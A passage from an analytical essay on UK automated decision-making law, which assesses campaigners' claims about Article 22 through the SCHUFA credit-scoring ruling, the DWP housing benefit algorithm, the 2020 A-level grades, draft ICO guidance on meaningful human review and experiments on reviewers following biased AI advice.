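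SCHUFA argued that it made no decision about the applicant because it only produced a score and the lender decided how to use it. The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that, if only the lender made a decision, the applicant could ask only the lender for an explanation, and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

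The ruling considerably extended the EU article's scope by bringing credit agencies within it. The Court did not decide that the woman's score was unfair, and the ruling did not get her a loan. The Court sent the case back to Germany for the national court to consider whether German law validly authorised this kind of scoring. Delli Santi therefore overstated the ruling's effect when he said that Article 22 "has protected" people from unfair scoring.

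Later cases support him better. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 Austria's regulator ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under the EU article, and that two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on potential customers before visiting their homes.

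UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because it came after the Brexit transition period ended. Article 22A does not settle whether a credit score is itself a decision. A UK lender that simply follows an agency's score has probably taken a solely automated decision and must provide the safeguards. Whether the agency must also provide them depends on whether a UK court would treat the score as a decision. Applicants would want the court to do so, because the agency is the one that can explain the score.

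For most borrowers, replacing Article 22 changed less than delli Santi implied. Automated lending was already common. While the Lords were still debating the Bill, a peer wrote in Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that a machine might well decide whether someone got a loan. Lenders could rely on the exception for decisions necessary for entering into a contract. The old article, quoted in Devereux Chambers' *Autonomous decision making*, referred to a contract with "a data controller", which arguably allowed an agency to rely on the borrower's contract with the lender.

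Someone who applies online for a £3,000 loan and is automatically refused can still ask for a human review, as they could under the old Article 22. Like the warehouse applicant, they can no longer argue that automation was unnecessary, but there is little sign that this argument ever stopped a UK lender from automating its decisions.

### The housing benefit algorithm

Delli Santi wrote that algorithms at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had "falsely flagged 200.000 people for fraudulent activity". His source was a *Guardian* report from June 2024, based on figures the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained through freedom of information requests. The system looked for housing benefit claims that were likely to be wrong. Over three years, about two-thirds of the claims it marked as high risk turned out to be correct, so more than 200,000 people had gone through an unnecessary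 check. In a pilot, 64% of the flagged claims had involved the wrong amount of benefit, but once the system was in use, the figure was between 34% and 37% a year. Officials spent about £4.4 million on checks that saved no money.

"Fraudulent activity" is too strong. The headline delli Santi cited in his footnote refers to "possible fraud and error", and an error can be an innocent mistake by the claimant or an official.

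More importantly, the algorithm only chose which claims council staff would review. It did not decide whether anyone kept their benefit. Staff cleared two-thirds of the people it flagged, which suggests that they genuinely reviewed the claims rather than merely approving its output. The decisions about benefit were therefore only partly automated, and neither the old Article 22 nor Articles 22A to 22D, which replaced it, cover them.

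A claimant would find it hard to argue that the flag was itself a solely automated decision, much as the Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's score. The SCHUFA ruling depended on lenders following the score in almost every case, whereas council staff usually found that the flag was wrong. The claimant would also have to show that being selected for a check was as serious as being refused credit. A court might see the check as an ordinary part of claiming a benefit, even though it may feel that serious to someone who has to find payslips and bank statements while worrying about the rent.

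The case therefore provides little evidence on whether Parliament should have kept the old bar. It is much better evidence for delli Santi's other proposal, to extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions. He said the ICO made the same recommendation in its response to the government's 2021 consultation. Human review protected people from losing money they were entitled to, but it did not stop a poor model from sending officials to the wrong households. The people affected had no right under Article 22 to learn that an algorithm had selected them or to challenge the reasons for their selection.

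Evidence about another DWP system makes the proposal more persuasive. Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal assessment of a machine-learning model that vets requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, and the *Guardian* reported on it in December 2024. The department had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model recommended for investigation. The department replied that a member of staff always made the final decision and that it had no immediate concerns about discrimination.

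That reply addresses only part of the problem. Suppose two groups of claimants make mistakes equally often, but the model sends twice as many people from one group for investigation. Even if staff judge every case perfectly, they will investigate more innocent people in that group and catch more of its mistakes.

An extension that gave claimants a right to information and an explanation would help them, because they lack that right now. Extending the old prohibition as well might achieve less, because the government could ask Parliament for the necessary power and then rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law.

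### A-level grades in 2020

Open Rights Group (2024) used a different public sector example, the 2020 A-level results, in a joint letter with trade unionists, academics and campaigners to Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The letter said that individuals could challenge the results under the existing law but not under the proposed changes. It is doubtful both that the existing law allowed such a challenge and that the proposed changes would prevent one.

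The government had cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, then used a statistical model to calculate how many of each grade a school should receive, based mainly on its past results and its current pupils' earlier attainment. In larger classes, the model assigned those grades in rank order, without using the teachers' predictions. If it allotted two A grades to a class of 20, the third-ranked pupil could not get one, however good their work was. Almost 40% of grades were lower than the teachers had predicted. The government abandoned the model four days after pupils received their results.

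Ofqual did not accept that Article 22 applied. The ICO said at the time that Ofqual had told it no automated decision-making took place, because teachers and exam board staff were involved in deciding the grades. The ICO did not rule on whether this was right, and no court had to after the government changed course.

Both sides had reasonable arguments. A teacher's ranking was a human judgement about each pupil, and it strongly affected the grade. However, the teachers did not know what grade a rank would produce, and nobody reconsidered each pupil's result before issuing it. A court following the Amsterdam judges' approach might have found that the teachers had supplied data for the decision without making it.

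The claim about the new law is wrong as stated. If the grades were solely automated decisions, each pupil could contest them under Article 22C, and if they were not, the old Article 22 would not have helped either.

The letter would have been right that pupils would lose a way to challenge the whole system. Under the old article, they could have argued that the exam boards needed an exception to use the model to decide grades, although the boards might have replied that the law authorised it. Under the new one, they can ask for individual reviews. With around 280,000 grades marked down and university places about to fill, reviews would have been a slow way to fix a fault that affected everyone. A reviewer who applied the same limit on A grades would have reached the same result.

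*Letter to Peter Kyle*, Open Rights Group's press release accompanying the letter, added the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. People decided to prosecute, so this is another example of harm from a system that informed human decisions, and the old Article 22 would not have covered it.

### The UK record

None of the successful cases that delli Santi and his allies cited came from a UK court or the ICO. Besides the Dutch and EU rulings, the joint letter to the Commons committee mentioned a decision by Italy's regulator against Deliveroo, which had used an automated platform to manage more than 8,000 riders. The campaigners had good reason to mention a British success if they knew of one. It appears that no UK court has overturned a decision under the old Article 22 and that the ICO has not fined anyone for breaching it.

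Pa Edrissa Manjang, a British courier, lost access to the Uber Eats app after failing its facial recognition checks. He brought a claim against an Uber company for race discrimination under the Equality Act, rather than under Article 22. Uber settled in 2024, so the tribunal never ruled on whether the system had discriminated.

Article 22 may have had some effect in the UK despite the lack of cases there. Some employers may have kept a recruiter involved on legal advice, and nobody would have reported that as a victory for the article. But without UK cases, the claim that it was "highly effective" rests on what courts and regulators did elsewhere, often years after the decisions in question. The British drivers won in Amsterdam with the support of a trade union and a specialist campaign group, which most rejected applicants do not have.

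Many people may also not know they can ask for a human. According to PPC Land, a survey the Dutch regulator published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had this right. That is a bigger problem under the UK's new articles, which depend more on people objecting.

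## Meaningful human review: what the law requires and whether it works

A human can take part in an automated decision before the organisation makes it, or reconsider it afterwards if the person affected asks. *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), calls the first human involvement and the second human intervention. If the human involvement is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated and Articles 22A to 22D do not apply. Otherwise, human intervention is one of the safeguards the organisation must provide.

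The old Article 22 gave organisations a reason to involve a person from the start, because a solely automated decision needed an exception. The new articles usually let them offer human intervention afterwards instead. Delli Santi objected that people would have to police systems they cannot inspect. A recruiter who takes part in every decision has a chance to catch a mistake about any of the 900 warehouse applicants, whereas one who reconsiders rejections on request can help only those who ask.

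The draft guidance would narrow the gap. The retailer would have to explain the rejected applicant's result to her, rather than repeat its privacy notice, and tell her how to challenge the result. The ICO says it should do both when it gives her the decision. The explanation should cover which factors contributed, whether the tool profiled her and whether another organisation's data influenced the result. She might learn that her postcode had lowered her score, but not how the tool had treated other applicants.

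The ICO also says organisations should track how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. If its reviewers overturned seven of 70 rejections, the retailer would have good reason to look again at the applicants who had not complained. In the draft, the ICO tells the retailer to look for problems in the system, but does not tell it to reopen other people's cases.

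Delay is harder to fix. Article 22C sets no deadline, but the draft gives organisations up to a month to act on a challenge, and another two months for complex challenges. By then the retailer will probably have filled the job. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a US campaign group, warned in its consultation response that a rejection may be "unfixable" once someone else has the job. It added that people who challenge a decision about housing or food support may have to go without while they wait.

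### The standard for taking part

Article 22A leaves open what makes human involvement meaningful. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), another part of the draft, the regulator says that the person taking part should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
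- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks; and
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every person, because spot checks leave the remaining cases unreviewed. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision. Neither designing the system nor entering the data it uses counts as involvement. The point about data entry would have made it harder for Ofqual to argue that the 2020 A-level grades were not automated, although ranking pupils takes much more judgement than entering data.

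One of the ICO's examples meets the requirement for meaningful human review because a manager makes the decision. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, which prompts an HR manager to review the data before deciding to issue a warning.

Little of this is new. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must not be "a token review", as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining automated decision-making*. The ICO says it had long taken the same position in its guidance and that Parliament has now clarified it. This gives some support to delli Santi's claim that the new articles added nothing, at least for organisations that already followed the guidance. But a court that could depart from a regulator's guidance has to apply the words of a statute.

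The list omits the time a reviewer needs. A recruiter could read 900 CVs in 30 hours at two minutes each, or in two and a half hours at ten seconds each. Someone with ten seconds can hardly take the relevant data into account, so the faster review ought not to count as meaningful, but the retailer could argue that many CVs need only a glance. A fixed minimum would be arbitrary, but the number of cases per reviewer per hour is one of the few things a regulator could easily check, and the guidance would be stronger if organisations were asked to justify that number.

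The ICO's choice of verbs also leaves room for argument. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the ICO uses "must", "should" and "could" to distinguish legal requirements from good practice. It uses "must" for the rule that review comes before the decision takes effect, but only "should" for the five criteria and the advice to keep a record of what the reviewer did.

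In the ICO's view, some automatic rejections fall outside the rules because a system makes no decision when it merely applies a simple rule that a human has set. Employers apply such rules through yes-or-no "kill questions", which reject applicants for reasons such as lacking the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. If the warehouse applicant misreads a question about her forklift licence and clicks "no", the software can reject her, and on this reading Article 22C gives her no right to have a human correct the mistake.

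None of this guidance is final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO said it would withdraw the previous version only once it had finalised the new one. On 30 September the Information Commission replaced the ICO, with a board instead of a single commissioner but the same role and powers, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) explains. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the regulator's report on online advertising, dated 13 November, still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The regulator also plans a statutory code of practice, which will carry more weight in enforcement. Ministers could make regulations that override its view of what counts as meaningful.

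### What employers actually do

On the same day as the draft, the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a study based on evidence from more than 30 employers that agreed to talk to its staff between March 2025 and January 2026. These employers mostly used automated tools early in the recruitment process, to score CVs, written answers, interview transcripts or performance in behavioural games. One company received around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate places, and used a personality assessment to narrow down the applicants.

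Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions. They told managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to choose by hand who went through to the next stage. But the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the study, describes a manager whose tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. Though trained to review everyone, the manager concentrates on the greens, reads some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked to reject them.

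A single hiring round can therefore be partly automated for some applicants and solely automated for others. Human reviewers looked at the candidates who did well, but not at those who most needed someone to notice a mistake.

Organisations describe their own oversight much more favourably. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), an impact assessment of the draft, cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. The survey covered AI in general, so it does not contradict the recruitment study, but the employers in that study also believed that their managers were checking. In a survey by the background-checking company Zinc, 37% of 1,000 UK HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

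The study was not an audit, and the ICO says only that "most" or "many" of the employers fell short, without giving numbers. It did not examine outcomes, so it does not show how many good candidates the tools rejected. Employers that volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably not the most careless, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

The ICO finished gathering evidence in January 2026, before the new articles took effect, so these employers were still subject to the old Article 22. Many relied on consent or contract to process applicants' data, which the ICO considers unlikely to be appropriate in most recruitment. They would have had trouble using the same grounds to claim an exception to Article 22. Some were probably breaking the old rule without knowing it, which is hard to reconcile with delli Santi's description of it as "highly effective".

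The findings are just as unfavourable to the new rules. Because employers did not think they were automating decisions, they had not put the required safeguards in place. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, many had ordinary procedures for contesting recruitment decisions that they could build on. But most of the privacy information the ICO reviewed was too vague to tell candidates how employers were using automated decisions, and candidates who do not know that their rejection was automated have little reason to ask for human review.

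The ICO now expects employers either to involve a human meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or to accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. An employer with 10,000 applications will usually find it cheaper to provide the safeguards. The reform may therefore lead more employers to acknowledge that their decisions are automated, while reducing the number of human reviewers, roughly as both ministers and delli Santi predicted.

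EPIC feared a "massive loophole" if someone simply acts on a system's conclusion. The draft closes it in principle, because the ICO would treat that decision as solely automated. But a rejected candidate would struggle to prove that this happened, since she cannot tell whether the manager spent five minutes on her answers or half a second, and the employer may have kept no record.

### Extending the right to partly automated decisions

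Both of delli Santi's briefings recommended that the rights under Article 22 "should be expanded to partly automated decision-making". The recruitment study, which appeared a year after the second briefing, supports this better than most of the arguments he used. At present, an employer that wrongly believes its managers are meaningfully involved thinks it owes applicants nothing under Article 22C. If the safeguards also covered partly automated decisions, that mistake would matter much less, because the employer would have to explain the rejection and offer a review however long the manager had looked at the screen.

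He said that the ICO had recommended the same extension in 2021. The ICO's response to that year's consultation raised it as something the government could consider. By 2025 the ICO was supporting clause 80, which did not cover partly automated decisions.

In December 2024, peers in committee debated a narrower version that would have covered "predominantly" automated decisions. In posts about the debate, delli Santi reported that Lord Clement-Jones supported the change and rejected Viscount Camrose's arguments against it, while Baroness Jones opposed it for the government. Delli Santi found her reply vague. Clement-Jones called the debate unsatisfactory and wanted further discussion before the Bill's next stage, but the Act does not include the change.

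The choice between "predominantly" and "partly" makes a large difference to who is covered. "Predominantly" would probably cover the red candidates, whose rejections depended almost entirely on the score. It would probably not cover the housing benefit claimants in delli Santi's example, because an algorithm chose whom to check but council staff decided what each person was owed. "Partly" could cover them, along with the employee whose lateness a clocking-in system recorded.

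It would also cover many other decisions, because employers, banks and councils routinely consult software output before deciding anything about a person. If Parliament extended the old prohibition to all such decisions, each would need a basis in contract, law or explicit consent, and managers would struggle to issue an ordinary warning. Extending only the rights to information and challenge would be far more workable.

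Even that version might lead some employers to stop paying people to read every application properly. Employers that do so are now exempt from the safeguards, and they would lose that incentive if the same duties applied either way. Parliament could keep part of the incentive by requiring only an explanation when a human was meaningfully involved, and the full safeguards when nobody was.

Some critics of the reform would not simply reinstate Article 22. Summers (2025), a research fellow at Public Law Project, agreed in *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* that the Bill watered down protection and that the effect of a decision matters whatever type of data lies behind it. However, he argued that a rule requiring a human for some decisions and not for others will suit public bodies less and less as they automate. He would make the degree of human involvement depend on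 how much empathy, judgement or discretion a decision needs, and would rewrite the rules of administrative law accordingly. His proposal is closer to delli Santi's wider scope than to the old bar, since both treat automation as a matter of degree. But administrative law governs public authorities, so it would not help someone rejected by a private retailer.

### Whether reviewers correct the system

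All of these proposals assume that a human will notice when the system is wrong. Summers doubted this because reviewers may lack the technical knowledge to understand a system or the time to review its decisions. Experiments also suggest that people follow bad advice even when they are free to reject it.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study of 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some participants made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system that discriminated, and others with advice from one programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias when the system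 was fair, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations. The researchers matched the candidates' qualifications and varied the signs of their race, such as their names. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations first could make participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes, so it may be possible to reduce the problem.

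The participants made simulated decisions, with no real vacancy to fill or colleague to answer to. Real recruiters might take more care, or less if they had 900 applications to get through. The results are awkward for the law because the participants were not rubber-stamping in the ICO's sense. They could see the candidates' details and had the power to disagree. A recruiter who behaved the same way after some training might well satisfy the ICO's criteria, and the biased decision would then fall outside Articles 22A to 22D.

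Reviewers do not always defer to the algorithm. Council staff cleared about two-thirds of the housing benefit claims that the government's algorithm had flagged. One likely reason is that they collected payslips and bank statements, which they could use to check whether the flag was right. A recruiter who sees only a CV and a score has much less evidence, and will not find out later whether a rejected candidate would have been good at the job. If this explanation is right, asking reviewers to gather or consider independent evidence would improve review more than giving them authority they rarely use.

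The experiments therefore weaken the case for the old bar on solely automated decisions. Where no exception applied, its main effect was to require a human in the decision, and a human who adopts the system's bias adds cost but little protection. The bar could still discourage organisations from using doubtful tools at all, but neither experiment tested this.

The experiments also cast doubt on the new safeguards, because human intervention relies on someone disagreeing with a machine. A reviewer who handles a complaint is in a somewhat better position, because the applicant has said what she thinks went wrong and may have sent new evidence. The draft guidance says the reviewer should consider that evidence, but as good practice rather than a legal requirement. However, the experiments did not test reviews of this kind, and the reviewer may be reluctant to overturn a result the employer has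 already announced.

Under delli Santi's wider scope, people would learn that a system had influenced a decision about them, even where an official or manager made the final choice, and they could respond. But this would not make the official or manager less likely to follow the system. An explanation given to one applicant also would not reveal that a tool favoured another group. Employers are best placed to find that out, but the ICO found that only a few of those it spoke to regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias.
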